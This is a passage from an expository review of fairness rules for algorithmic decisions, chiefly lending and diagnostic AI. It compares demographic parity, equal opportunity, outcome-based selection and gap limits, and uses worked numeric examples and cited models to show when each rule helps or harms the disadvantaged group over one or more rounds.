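| Loss from accepting all of A's bad applicants | Good applicants accepted in A, single cut-off | Good applicants accepted in B, single cut-off | Good applicants accepted in each group, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 63% | 93% | 66% |
| 1.3 | 45% | 58% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 18% | 6% |

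Equal opportunity helps A slightly in the first row and hurts both groups in the other two. In every case, a smaller share of the people accepted from A turn out to be good (Theorem 3).

A single cut-off is itself a constraint here, because the score is more informative in one group than in the other. With no rule, the lender in the table would accept 33% of A's good applicants in every row. Under equal opportunity, it would still accept a smaller share of them when the loss is 1.3 or 1.5.

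Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to encourage investment in prediction. Fu and colleagues disagree partly because of how they model effort. Their lender buys one level of effort for everyone and cannot spend money specifically on predicting A better, which is the investment Hardt and colleagues had in mind.

Some evidence suggests that prediction works less well for some groups. On 3,776 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, Fu and colleagues' best model was right 73% of the time for men and 65% for women. But their finding about investment is theoretical, and they give no example of a lender that cut its spending on prediction because of a fairness rule.

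### Equal accuracy in medical AI

Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, do allow separate investment in each group. A firm sells a diagnostic tool to a physician and chooses how accurate to make it for advantaged and disadvantaged patients. Accuracy costs more for disadvantaged patients because there is less data on them. The physician consults the tool when unsure of the right treatment. Each use costs the patient something and earns the physician a payment, so the physician sometimes uses the tool when the patient would be better off without it.

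The rule they examine requires equal accuracy and not equal selection rates, so it is only a relative of the parity rules in lending. The firm responds by raising accuracy for disadvantaged patients a little and cutting it for advantaged patients by more. Suppose the groups are the same size and accuracy costs twice as much for the disadvantaged one. The right treatment is worth 100 to a patient, using the tool costs the patient 20, and the payment makes the physician act as if it cost only 4. With a suitable price for the tool, the model's formulas give:

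| Patients | Accuracy | Share for whom the physician uses the tool | Tool's average effect on patient welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, no mandate | 80% | 52% | −1.56 |
| Disadvantaged, no mandate | 65% | 22% | −2.31 |
| Either group, equal accuracy | 70% | 32% | −2.56 |

The mandate makes both groups worse off. The tool becomes less accurate for advantaged patients. It improves somewhat for disadvantaged patients, but the physician now uses it too often for them.

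But the tool was already doing more harm than good before the mandate. More generally, if the physician faces no legal liability, the formulas imply that equal accuracy can lower disadvantaged patients' welfare only when the tool is already lowering it on average. The underlying problem is that the physician is paid for each use. Luan and colleagues find that disadvantaged patients gain from the mandate if using the tool is a net cost to the physician. A regulator in this position should probably change the payment before giving up on equal accuracy.

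Liability can also harm the patients it is meant to protect. Since 2024, a federal rule has barred American healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In the model, a physician who is liable for the errors of a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients consults it less often for them. Over part of the range of liability levels, greater liability reverses this effect because it gives the firm a reason to improve the tool for those patients.

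### Whether equality is worth the loss

A defender of parity can reply that equality matters in itself and is worth some loss of welfare. Hu and Chen accept that a sum of welfare leaves out some reasons to limit inequality.

This is a reasonable answer to levelling down when only the better-off group loses. It is more convincing when people compete for the same thing. If fewer men see an advertisement for a flat, the women who see it have a better chance of getting the flat. It is much less convincing for cancer screening, because missing one patient's tumour doesn't help anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* concludes that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, partly because developers don't collect the evidence needed to justify it.

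The reply also applies to some cases in which both groups lose, but in those cases equality is achieved by making the protected group worse off. When the loss from A's bad applicants is 1.3 in the lending table, equal opportunity gives good applicants in both groups the same chance of a loan by cutting that chance from 45% to 26% in A. A regulator acting on A's behalf would need some reason to think A's members would accept this. For Hu and Chen's classifiers, the reply works only if a smaller ε narrows the gap in acceptances as well as the gap in average scores. If Meta could have balanced its audiences without losing so many viewers, the value of balance doesn't justify the loss.

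The reply doesn't work when the mistake is about utilities. In that example, the rule makes the groups equal on the regulator's measure, but A falls from 7 loans to 6 while B stays at 14, so the gap in what borrowers care about widens.

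## What changes when decisions are repeated and people respond

The harm and benefit described so far come from a single round of decisions. A real bank decides again the next year, after its earlier loans have changed people's scores. People also respond to how they are treated. A worker may not bother to train if promotion looks either certain or impossible, and an applicant whom banks keep refusing may stop applying for credit. The effect of a rule over many rounds could therefore be better or worse than its effect after one.

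### Lower standards and the incentive to acquire skills

Economists worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models employers who assign each worker to an ordinary job or a better one. Workers can do the better job only if they have already invested effort in preparing for it, such as by working hard at school. Employers can't see who has made this investment, so they use a noisy signal, such as a test or an interview, and give the better job to everyone whose result meets a standard.

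In Coate and Loury's model, two groups start out identical but can end up unequal. If employers believe that few members of group A invest in skills, they hold A to a higher standard. This can reduce the return on investing, so few members of A invest and the employers' belief turns out to be right. Coate and Loury asked whether affirmative action, which they modelled as equal promotion rates, would eliminate this stereotype.

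It can fail because employers who still hold the belief have to lower A's standard to comply, and A's workers may then expect promotion without the skills. Whether this happens depends on how low the standard goes. In the model, a worker's gain from investing is

w × [P(promoted | qualified) − P(promoted | unqualified)],

where w is the value of the better job. The difference in brackets is small when the standard is so high that almost nobody passes, and small again when it is so low that almost everybody does. It is largest when the standard sits at the result that qualified and unqualified workers are equally likely to get. Lowering a standard towards that point strengthens the incentive to invest, and lowering it further weakens it.

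In an invented example, a test has three results. Qualified workers get a good result 40% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time. Unqualified workers get an unclear result 30% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time. The better job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of investing is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 1 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 2 by promoting an unqualified one.

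| | Group B | Group A, no rule | Group A, equal promotion rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that lead to promotion | Good or unclear | Good only | Good, unclear and 57% of poor |
| Share promoted | 79% | 16% | 79% |
| Share who invest | 70% | 40% | 30% |

The rule leaves A less skilled than before, and employers' low opinion of the group is still correct. This requires A to be less than about 19% of the workforce. If A were larger, employers would rather promote fewer people from B. The same rule also allows a much better result. If employers expected 70% of A to invest, they would use B's standard for A, and 70% would invest. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, call the good result the benign equilibrium and the bad one the patronising equilibrium. In this example, if 40% of A invest at the start and each side responds to what the other did last time,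 the group moves to the patronising equilibrium, with the share who invest falling to 35%, then 32%, and settling at 30%.

A benefits here in that its members get the better job five times as often. The harm is that this gain lasts only as long as the rule does, which was Coate and Loury's main concern. They found that parity must eliminate the stereotype in some circumstances but can worsen it in others that are equally plausible.

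### How parity can break an equality that would have arisen anyway

*From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* replaces the workers' calculation with a general rule for how a group changes. If a share q of a group is qualified in one round, the share in the next is

q′ = q·f₁ + (1 − q)·f₀,

where f₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and f₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both chances may depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution selected from that group. The institution can tell who is qualified, so without a constraint it selects exactly those people. Under demographic parity, as described earlier, it either turns away qualified people in B or accepts unqualified people in A.

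Suppose both groups would reach the same level of qualification without the rule. If the institution complies by turning away people in B, both groups still reach that level, though the institution never earns more than it would have without the rule. If it complies by accepting unqualified people in A, B still reaches that level, but A may settle below it.

A made-up example shows how parity in selection rates can hold back a disadvantaged group, A. Suppose that in each round, qualified people have a 90% chance of staying qualified. Unqualified people have a 30% chance of becoming qualified, minus one percentage point for every 1% of their group that the institution selects while unqualified, with a minimum of 5%. If the institution selects no unqualified people, any group ends up 75% qualified. Now suppose group B is already at 75% and A is at 50%. Parity makes the institution select an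 extra 25% of A, all of them unqualified, which cuts unqualified members' chance of becoming qualified to 5%. In the next round, A falls to 47.5% instead of rising to 60%, and it eventually settles at 33%. If A had started at 65%, the extra selection would have been small enough for A to catch up. In this example, A catches up under parity only if it starts above 60%.

More often, the groups would probably stay unequal without a rule. The paper proves that turning people away in B then leads to equality under fairly general conditions, including that staying qualified is no harder than becoming qualified. But the population ends up no more qualified than before, and possibly less. Any loss falls on B, because the institution treats A as it did without the rule. Accepting unqualified people in A may not produce equality, but if it does, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would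 have been without the rule. Accepting them may also earn the institution more over time, if the groups would have converged slowly on their own and the rule speeds this up.

These results show what can happen for some choices of f₀ and f₁, so an assessor needs to know which choice resembles the case at hand.

### Whether being accepted helps or discourages

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, make that choice explicit. In their model, the institution sees only a score, which is higher on average for qualified people. After each decision, a person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they were qualified and whether they were accepted. Each group therefore has four chances to estimate. If g₁ is the average chance that a qualified person stays qualified and g₀ the average chance that an unqualified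 person becomes qualified, a group stops changing when the share qualified is

q = g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀).

Zhang and colleagues prove that the two groups always have at least one such resting point, and give conditions for there to be only one. (Even then the groups might not reach it. In some of their simulations of criminal justice, the rates swung back and forth indefinitely.)

Acceptance may give people resources or encouragement, or it may lead them to stop trying. Zhang and colleagues call these the "leg-up" effect and "lack of motivation", and the effect of a constraint depends on which is stronger. If the groups' scores are equally informative and the groups differ only in how they respond to decisions, both demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap between the groups or leave it unchanged when the leg-up effect is stronger for everyone, and widen it or leave it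 unchanged when lack of motivation is stronger for everyone.

Lending fits neither description, because a loan helps borrowers who repay and hurts those who default. Zhang and colleagues mention this mixed case but prove no comparable theorem for it, and warn that slight changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. Their formula still shows what can happen. The table gives the long-run share of a group that is qualified, using invented chances and holding the acceptance rates fixed:

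| Whom the institution accepts | Acceptance helps everyone | Acceptance discourages everyone | Acceptance helps the qualified and hurts the unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the qualified, 10% of the unqualified | 40% | 56% | 55% |
| 90% of the qualified, 40% of the unqualified | 60% | 44% | 65% |
| Everyone | 75% | 25% | 50% |

(In the first column, qualified people stay qualified 90% of the time if accepted and 70% if rejected, and unqualified people become qualified 30% of the time if accepted and 10% if rejected. The second column swaps the figures for accepted and rejected people. In the third, the four figures are 95%, 70%, 5% and 20%.)

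In the third column, the long-run result rises and then falls as the institution accepts more people, as the outcome curve does after one round, so repeating the decisions does not by itself remove the danger of accepting too many.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their model on the 2003 American credit scores. Demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. Equal opportunity could widen the gap in those rates when rejected borrowers who would have repaid were unlikely to stay creditworthy. These results are consistent with the 2018 simulation on the same scores, in which parity did harm because of the damage from default. Zhang and colleagues left out that damage by assuming that the leg-up effect was stronger for all borrowers. They cited research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment.

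They also show that if the groups would become equally qualified without a constraint, imposing either one leaves them unequally qualified whenever equally qualified people in the two groups tend to get different scores. They then consider a case where acceptance helps everyone, the groups respond to it identically, and the only difference is that unqualified people in A score lower than those in B. In that case, if the profit from a good decision is large enough relative to the loss from a bad one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualifications, while parity either narrows it or reverses it, leaving B behind.

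Both results concern the gap between the groups, which can narrow because B has declined. Anyone concerned with A's welfare should look at A's own long-run level.

### When a fairer rule also costs the bank less

In *Fairness is not static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues ran an early simulation of repeated lending, with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. According to Palit and colleagues' summary, a lender that met equal opportunity in each round harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a lender that only maximised profit did not. They also report that looking one step ahead failed to predict the long-term behaviour. Recent work has been more favourable to fairness rules, at least mild ones.

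Valdrighi and colleagues consider a bank that chooses its cut-offs to minimise

(1 − λ) × (the bank's loss) + λ × (unfairness),

where the fairness weight λ runs from 0 to 1. On the current population, a larger λ always means a loss at least as high for the bank. But the bank's decisions change people's scores, and the bank then applies the same cut-offs to the changed population. Valdrighi and colleagues say that a larger weight dominates a smaller one if, at that point, neither the bank's loss nor the unfairness is higher and at least one of them is lower. In that case there was no good reason to choose the smaller weight.

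Their main theorem is about a rule that reduces the higher refusal rate instead of equalising the two rates. They prove that all sufficiently small weights, including zero, are dominated if lending to someone in A at the bank's break-even point leaves that person, on average, a better prospect for the bank than refusing them would.

For a bank that loses money only on loans it makes, this condition is easy to meet. Take a borrower at the 80% break-even point of the lending example, whose first loan earns the bank nothing on average. Suppose that repaying it would raise the borrower's chance of repaying the next loan to 85%, which makes the next loan worth 0.25. A default would lower the chance, but then the bank would refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Lending today is therefore worth 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 to the bank in the next round, and refusing is worth nothing. In general,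 the next-round benefit of lending at the break-even point is

−u₋ × (ρ⁺ − p),

where p is the bank's break-even point and ρ⁺ is the repayment chance after a successful loan. Here that is 4 × (85% − 80%) = 0.20. The benefit is positive as long as repaying a loan makes people better credit risks.

The theorem covers only what happens after the scores have changed, not what the bank gave up in the first round. This makes little difference at the break-even point, where the first loan costs the bank almost nothing, but it matters at lower scores. Suppose a repayment moves a borrower up one band in the lending example and a default moves them down two, which matches a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. A loan in band 3 loses the bank 0.25 in the first round and is expected to earn 0.19 in the second, from the 75% of borrowers who reach band 2. By the theorem's measure the bank has gained, but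 over the two rounds it has lost 0.06. It can expect another 0.48 in the third round, which more than covers the loss, provided the borrowers come back to the same bank.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the 2003 credit scores, with Black applicants making up 12% of the pool. The bank gained 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default, so its break-even point was 83.3%. The cut-off for Black applicants that maximised immediate profit was about 655. A default cost the borrower 150 points, and they varied the gain from repayment:

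| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that are dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at the first weight that is not |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants did not change. On these assumptions, the bank could lend to many more Black applicants and have lower losses after the scores changed.

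The result did not carry over to demographic parity. Under a rule that penalised the gap between the groups' refusal rates, the bank also raised the cut-off for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight of around 0.4. It lost more from refusing good borrowers in the larger group than it gained in the smaller one, and its later losses were lowest with no fairness weight. This is consistent with the theorem. For rules that equalise the groups, the theorem also requires that the bank's gain on A outweigh its loss on B, and that A not overtake B.

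A lower loss for the bank doesn't guarantee that borrowers are better off either. When repaying adds 75 points, the group's own break-even point is still 66.7%, so lowering the cut-off slightly from 83.3% is safe for borrowers, but lowering it a lot may harm them. These experiments also made lending look better for borrowers than the 2018 simulation did, because they assumed that an applicant loses 50 points when refused. Under that assumption, a loan is better for the applicant than a refusal whenever the chance of repaying is above 44%.

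### When the institution gains because borrowers decline

An institution's measure of loss can hide harm to borrowers. Many institutions judge a model by its accuracy, which counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. Suppose a borrower has a 50% chance of repaying, so the bank will be wrong half the time whether it lends or refuses. Suppose it lends, the borrower defaults, and their chance of repaying another loan falls to 20%. The bank can then refuse their next application and be wrong only 20% of the time, so the decline in the borrower's prospects has improved the bank's accuracy.

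Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme version on the credit data, in which repaying never raised a score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the fairness weight rose, the bank lent to more Black applicants who were more likely to default than repay, and the average chance of repayment among Black applicants fell. A bank that counted only profits and losses on its loans never did better with a positive weight than with a weight of zero. A bank that measured accuracy did better with some positive weights, so on that measure small fairness weights were dominated. An assessor should therefore ask how borrowers' own outcomes changed, and not treat greater accuracy as evidence that they benefited.

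### Applicants who stop applying

These lending models all assume that everyone applies in every round. Palit and colleagues dropped this assumption in Eutopia, their simulator of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Starting wealth comes from census records and is somewhat higher for the men. A borrower who repays gains wealth equal to 17% of the loan. People in a richer group apply more often, and each approval temporarily encourages more applications from the same group. A group that lenders keep refusing gradually applies less.

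Palit and colleagues simulated a lender that takes the population's response into account and learns its policy by trial and error over thousands of periods. They compared three goals for the lender: maximum profit, profit with a penalty for unequal true positive rates (equal opportunity), and profit with a penalty for a gap in average wealth between groups, which they call equality of outcome. Unlike demographic parity, which compares the groups' selection rates, equality of outcome compares how wealthy the groups become.

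| Lender's goal | Profit, as a share of the maximum | Final gap in average wealth | Men's wealth gain for each $1 gained by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 100% | $1,181,000 | $4.67 |
| Equal opportunity | 99% | $1,087,000 | $3.98 |
| Equal wealth | 65% | $46,500 | $1.05 |

Equal opportunity changed very little. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates, after which the penalty no longer affected its decisions. But the men, who were richer, had filed about four times as many applications as the women by the end and received about four times as many loans. The share of women who got a loan in any one period peaked early at 5 to 7% and then declined. Across three versions of equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, compared with about 1% under the equal-wealth goal.

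Palit and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that equal opportunity reproduces the harm found in 2018. In Eutopia, a default costs the borrower nothing, so nobody can lose by getting a loan. The gaps and growth ratios imply that women's average wealth rose by about $318,000 under the profit-maximising lender and $360,000 under equal opportunity. Equal opportunity therefore did neither active nor relative harm, but it improved only slightly on having no rule. It is also unclear whether the rule caused the exclusion, since even a profit-maximising lender that knew everyone's exact risk would approve only about half of each group.

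In the simulator, equal treatment of applicants can leave a population very unequal. A lender that approved every application satisfied both demographic parity and equal opportunity among applicants, but men's wealth still grew ten times as fast as women's. Compared with a lender maximising profit, one aiming for equal wealth roughly doubled women's gains and halved men's.

That result depended on a fixed penalty the researchers had chosen. When the lender adjusted the penalty over time, the gap stayed small, but the lender's profit fell to about a sixth of the maximum. In further tests with the adjustable penalty, doubling the strength of the population's response made the final gap nearly five times as wide on average, though results varied widely between runs. The ranking of the goals is therefore more reliable than the specific figures for profit and the gap.

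Discouragement also matters for demographic parity in the lending example, because the bank's choice depends on A's share of applicants. If years of refusals had cut this share from 18% to 10%, and the people still applying had the same spread of scores as before, parity would do active harm instead of slight relative harm. An assessor should measure A's share among current applicants and check whether the rule is likely to bring back people who stopped applying.

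### Two rounds in the lending example

The favourable results for mild fairness rules are compatible with the harm from full parity because they concern different borrowers. A second round of the lending example shows this. As before, a repayment moves a borrower up one band and a default moves them down two, and everyone then has the repayment chance of their new band. Under parity, the bank again chooses its most profitable common rate.

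| Rule | Share of A selected in round one | Change in A's mean after round one | Share of A in bands 1 and 2 after round one | Change in A's mean after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20% | +10.5 | 18% | +22.0 |
| Lend to bands 1 to 3 | 30% | +12.4 | 25.5% | +27.0 |
| Parity, A is 18% of applicants | 50% | +9.4 | 25.5% | +21.3 |
| Parity, A is 10% of applicants | 75% | −5.6 | 25.5% | −2.0 |

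The fourth column shows the share of A that the bank would now lend to without a constraint. Under the unconstrained rule, this share falls from 20% to 18% because some borrowers default and those the bank refused cannot improve. Lending to band 3 as well raises the share to 25.5%. Band 3 loans fall just below the bank's break-even point, and the theorem of Valdrighi and colleagues favours loans of this kind.

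Lending to people below band 3 adds nothing to this share after one round. A borrower in band 4 who repays only reaches band 3, and one in band 5 has an 18% chance of repaying the three loans in a row needed to reach band 2. Many of these borrowers default. When A is a tenth of applicants, the first round of parity leaves 23% of the group below band 5, although everyone started in band 5 or higher.

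In the second round, the advantage of the modest increase grows from 1.9 points to 5.1. The result for parity depends on how much the bank had to raise A's selection rate to reach it. When A is 18% of applicants, the relative harm shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.7, as borrowers who have moved up begin to benefit from further loans. When A is 10%, the mean recovers a little but stays below its starting point, and the shortfall against the unconstrained rule grows from 16 points to 24.

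## Choosing a rule that does not harm the group

When group A makes up a tenth of applicants in the running example, demographic parity lowers its mean score by 5.6 points. An assessor who finds this could recommend having no rule at all, but some alternatives would do more for A than the unconstrained bank does. With 1,000 applicants, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Change in A's mean | Change in B's mean | Bank's profit |
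|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20% | 75% | +10.5 | +42.2 | 404 |
| Demographic parity | 75% | 75% | −5.6 | +42.2 | 331 |
| Outcome-based selection | 30% | 75% | +12.4 | +42.2 | 401 |
| Parity, with A no worse off than unconstrained | 42.5% | 42.5% | +10.5 | +27.1 | 282 |
| Parity, stopping at A's break-even point | 30% | 30% | +12.4 | +19.1 | 210 |
| One lower cut-off for both groups | 30% | 85% | +12.4 | +44.1 | 379 |
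| No widening of the gap in mean scores | 30% | 19.4% | +12.4 | +12.4 | 139 |

Four of these rules raise group A's mean by 12.4 points, the largest increase possible at any selection rate. They differ in how much the bank and group B lose.

### Outcome-based selection

Liu and colleagues suggest aiming at A's outcome directly. The institution maximises the change in A's mean score, subject to a cap, δ, on the profit it gives up:

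maximise Δμ_A, subject to U(unconstrained) − U < δ.

The best policy is a threshold rule with the selection rate min(β*, β_max), where β* is the peak of A's outcome curve and β_max is the highest rate the budget allows (their Proposition 4.2). The bank lowers A's cut-off until the next borrower would no longer gain on average or the budget runs out.

In the running example, this means lending to band 3, which contains 10% of A. Each of these loans loses the bank 0.25, so the cost is 0.025 per member of A. That is 0.6% of the bank's profit when A is a tenth of applicants, and just under 5% when A is half. With a budget of 0.01 per member, the bank could lend to 24% of A, and the group's mean would rise by 11.25 points. A budget above 0.025 changes nothing, because the bank stops at the peak even if it has money left.

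This rule requires less information than parity does in some respects. Group B's scores and A's population share don't affect where the curve peaks. The cut-off is the group's break-even point, so the assessor mainly needs to know how often people near that point repay, and how repayment and default change their scores. Lenders may already have some of this information. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) suggests that lenders check their scoring systems by calculating the delinquency rate in each score interval. But those figures cover only people who got loans, which excludes band 3.

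The rule can fail if the assumed score changes are wrong. Suppose an assessor thought that a default lowered a borrower's score by 100 points when it actually lowered it by 150. The group's break-even point would appear to be 57%, the bank would lend to band 4 as well, and A's mean would rise by only 9.4 points, which is relative harm. Overestimating the penalty is safer. The bank would stop lending too early, and A would miss some or all of the possible gain.

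A tight budget also limits both the harm to borrowers and the bank's loss when the model's predictions are too optimistic. Each loan to band 4 loses the bank 1, so these loans use up the budget quickly. With any budget below 0.15 per member of A, the bank would have to stop before the selection rate reached 42.5%, where relative harm begins.

The formula must change for an extractive lender, because the peak lies below the lender's own selection rate. The lender described earlier, which lost only 0.5 on a default, accepted everyone in A and lowered the group's mean by 20.6 points. Cutting its rate to 30% would cost it 0.13 per member of A, over a third of its profit from the group. But with a budget of just over 0.05, it could end all loans to band 5, and A's mean would then rise by 9.4 points. The assessor should look for the lowest rate the budget allows, or β* if that is higher.

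Even with a perfect model, outcome-based selection treats similar people differently. An applicant in band 3 gets a loan if they belong to group A but not if they belong to group B, although band 3 applicants from both groups have a 75% chance of repaying and would gain equally from the loan.

### Adding a floor to parity

A regulator who wants to keep parity could also require that A do no worse than under the unconstrained rule. In the running example, this caps the common selection rate at 42.5%. The bank would prefer a higher rate, so it selects at the cap, where A's mean rises by 10.5 points, the same as under the unconstrained rule. A is therefore protected from harm but gains nothing, while B and the bank do much worse than under the unconstrained rule. B's selection rate falls from 75% to 42.5%, and the bank loses more than it would under ordinary parity.

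Stopping at the group's break-even point works better for A, whose mean rises by 12.4 points. However, B's rate must then fall to 30%, and the bank loses nearly half its profit. In both cases, the trouble comes from combining a floor with exact equality. If the regulator instead asked the bank to raise A's rate towards B's and stop at A's break-even point, B would keep its loans. In this example, this rule is the same as outcome-based selection.

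The break-even version is also easier to apply. The alternative, checking that A does no worse than under the unconstrained rule, requires an estimate of what the bank would do without a constraint, and the bank has a stake in that estimate. If the lender is extractive, its unconstrained rule is itself harmful, so a floor set by that rule might permit a great deal of harm.

Jabbari and Wang give the closest published condition. They call a policy non-degrading if it never selects anyone whose selection would both lose the institution money and lower their own expected score. Under the usual assumption about break-even points, everyone else gains from selection on average, so a non-degrading policy cannot do active harm. It can still do relative harm by selecting too few people, because the condition sets no minimum.

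The condition also fails to protect borrowers from an extractive lender. Loans that lower the borrower's score but earn the lender money do not count as degrading under this definition, so the lender that accepted everyone in A would pass. A regulator could prevent this by barring all loans that lower the borrower's expected score, even profitable ones.

Another family of rules, called minimax fairness, aims to improve the result for whichever group is worst off. Its guarantee depends on which result it measures. The version that Valdrighi and colleagues studied reduces the higher of the two groups' refusal rates. This protects access to loans but doesn't prevent over-selection, because it doesn't account for what happens to borrowers afterwards. In the running example, a minimax rule based on the change in mean score would set A's selection rate at 30%, because A gains less than B even at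 A's best rate. The rule would not require any cut in lending to B.

### One lower cut-off for both groups

The bank could treat both groups the same by lowering its single cut-off from its own break-even point to the borrowers' break-even point. It would then lend to everyone in bands 1 to 3. Group A would get the same result as under outcome-based selection, and group B's mean would rise too, from +42.2 to +44.1.

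This costs 25 per 1,000 applicants whatever A's share of applicants, because 10% of each group is in band 3. When A is a tenth of applicants, this is ten times the cost of outcome-based selection, because most of the extra borrowers belong to B. It is about a third of the cost of parity.

The rule leaves the gap in selection rates at 55 percentage points, so it would disappoint a regulator who wanted equal access. If the same score corresponds to a different chance of repayment in each group, a single cut-off will be too high for one group or too low for the other.

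### The price of limiting the gap

Jabbari and Wang propose constraining the gap between the groups' mean scores. Their rule, α-fairness, requires the gap after the decisions to be no more than α. They measure the cost with the price of fairness:

price of fairness = the maximum, over all possible cases, of 1 − (best profit under the constraint / best profit without it).

A price of 0 means the constraint never reduces profit, and a price of 1 means that in the worst case it eliminates all profit.

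They prove that the price over a single round can get arbitrarily close to 1 as α approaches 0 (Theorem 2). In their example, everyone in the advantaged group is certain to repay, while everyone in the disadvantaged group has a slightly lower score, exactly at the bank's break-even point. All the bank's profit therefore comes from the advantaged group. But each loan to that group raises its mean, and the bank cannot raise the other group's mean by as much. To keep the gap between the means close to zero, the bank must refuse nearly all its profitable borrowers.

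The same thing happens in the running example, which isn't designed to be a worst case. Suppose the regulator set α equal to the current gap, so that lending could not widen it. A's mean can rise by at most 12.4 points, so B's can rise by no more than that. The bank has to cut its lending to B from 75% of the group to 19.4%, and it loses 66% of its profit. Group A does no better than under outcome-based selection, which costs the bank less than 1% of its profit.

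The problem remains even when the groups are similar. Theorem 3 covers non-degrading policies for two groups with almost identical score distributions. Nearly everyone in both groups has almost no chance of repaying, so the bank cannot lend to them. Its profit comes from a tiny share of the advantaged group, and a strict enough limit on the gap rules out most loans to that share. The price therefore approaches 1 again as α shrinks.

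Jabbari and Wang also show that the bank loses less profit when the disadvantaged group is reasonably profitable and lending to its members raises their mean enough to satisfy the constraint. Even then, the strongest guarantee is only that the bank will keep about an eighth of its profit.

### Investing over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang's more hopeful results concern a bank that lends repeatedly. The simplest policy they study selects everyone in both groups who is expected to improve, which in the running example means bands 1 to 3. This policy applies the single lower cut-off in every round. The bank loses money on band 3 at first, but borrowers who keep repaying become profitable. As the number of rounds grows, the early losses become negligible compared with the later profits.

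The paper proves two versions of this:

| | Scores change after every loan (Theorem 4) | Scores change after a batch of loans (Theorem 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the bank selects | People expected to improve who have never defaulted | Everyone expected to improve |
| Main assumption | Anyone expected to improve is very unlikely to default, and each repayment cuts the risk by at least two thirds | The expected score change is a positive whole number |
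| Stated effect on the gap in means | Shrinks by a set amount | Shrinks |
| Long-run price of fairness | Close to zero | Zero |

Both theorems hold with probability at least 99%, given enough rounds and values of α that are not too small. They also assume that the bank never makes degrading loans and that the advantaged group's lead comes from people worth lending to.

The assumptions behind Theorem 4 exclude the borrowers who matter most here, those between the two break-even points. In the running example, these borrowers default 20% to 33% of the time, which is far from "very unlikely". A bank following this policy would also never lend again to the quarter of band 3 borrowers who default on their first loan.

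Theorem 5 avoids this by averaging over many loans before anyone's score changes, which reduces the effect of luck. It requires at least 5(c₊ − c₋) log T loans per borrower in each round, where T is the number of rounds. With score changes of +75 and −150 points and ten rounds, that is about 2,600 loans. A less cautious calculation would give a smaller number, but the result doesn't describe a bank that reviews a borrower after each loan.

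The claim about the gap has a more basic problem. In the proofs, everyone the bank invests in eventually reaches the top score, so only the people it refuses can maintain a gap between the groups. That is true only if the same share of each group reaches the top. In the running example, the bank would invest in 30% of A and 85% of B. If band 1 were the top of the scale, bands were 75 points apart and everyone in bands 2 and 3 reached band 1, A's mean would rise by 22.5 points and B's by 33.75, widening the gap by about 11 points.

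Investment would still benefit A. If the bank lent only to bands 1 and 2, A's mean would rise by just 7.5 points on the same assumptions. The policy is therefore a reasonable way to avoid harm, but an assessor should not expect it to make the groups equal when one has far fewer people worth investing in.

The investment policy costs the bank little in the long run, mainly because a patient bank would make these loans anyway. In their proof, Jabbari and Wang compare the investment policy with the most profitable policy over all rounds, which also brings everyone who can improve to the top score. In the model, later profits count as much as earlier ones and borrowers never leave. But a real bank discounts future profits, and a rival may lend to its borrowers once they have become good risks. A regulator might therefore need to compensate the first lender, for example by guaranteeing part of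 its loans to band 3.

The experiments offer some support. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with 70% of them in the advantaged group, and compared the investment policy with three alternatives:

- maximising immediate profit
- maximising profit with a loose limit on the gap
- forcing the expected gap to zero in every round

The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the others. But this simulation used invented scores, and the paper used the 2003 credit data only for single-round tests.

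In the listed baseline settings, the bank gains or loses 2 on a loan, while a borrower gains 2 points or loses 14. The bank therefore breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment and the borrower at 87.5%, but the theorems assume that the bank's break-even point is the higher one. According to the paper, all its cases satisfy this assumption, so one of the figures may be a misprint. If the figures are correct, the bank maximising immediate profit did so through loans that damaged its own future customers, and it would be easier to outperform than an ordinary bank.

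### The case for keeping simple parity

All the alternatives that stop at the group's break-even point require an estimate of how loans affect borrowers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this estimate determines whether outcome-based selection could work as regulation. Demographic parity can be checked without the estimate, because a regulator only has to count the applications and approvals in each group. A journalist or a campaign group can do the same if the bank publishes those figures.

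A bank can also dispute the assumptions of an outcome model. In the running example, a bank that did not want to lend to band 3 could claim that repayment raises a borrower's score by 50 points instead of 75. The group's break-even point would then be 75%, band 3 loans would bring no expected benefit, and the bank could keep its existing policy. A regulator would struggle to refute the claim because researchers have measured the gain from repayment much less well than the penalty for default.

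But selection rates can also be manipulated. A bank can raise A's rate without making new loans by discouraging A's weaker applicants from applying. It can also meet the target by choosing borrowers carelessly, as Hardt and colleagues objected, and the extractive lender that accepted everyone would meet it too. An audit of selection rates can therefore show whether a bank followed the rule, but not whether the rule helped the group.

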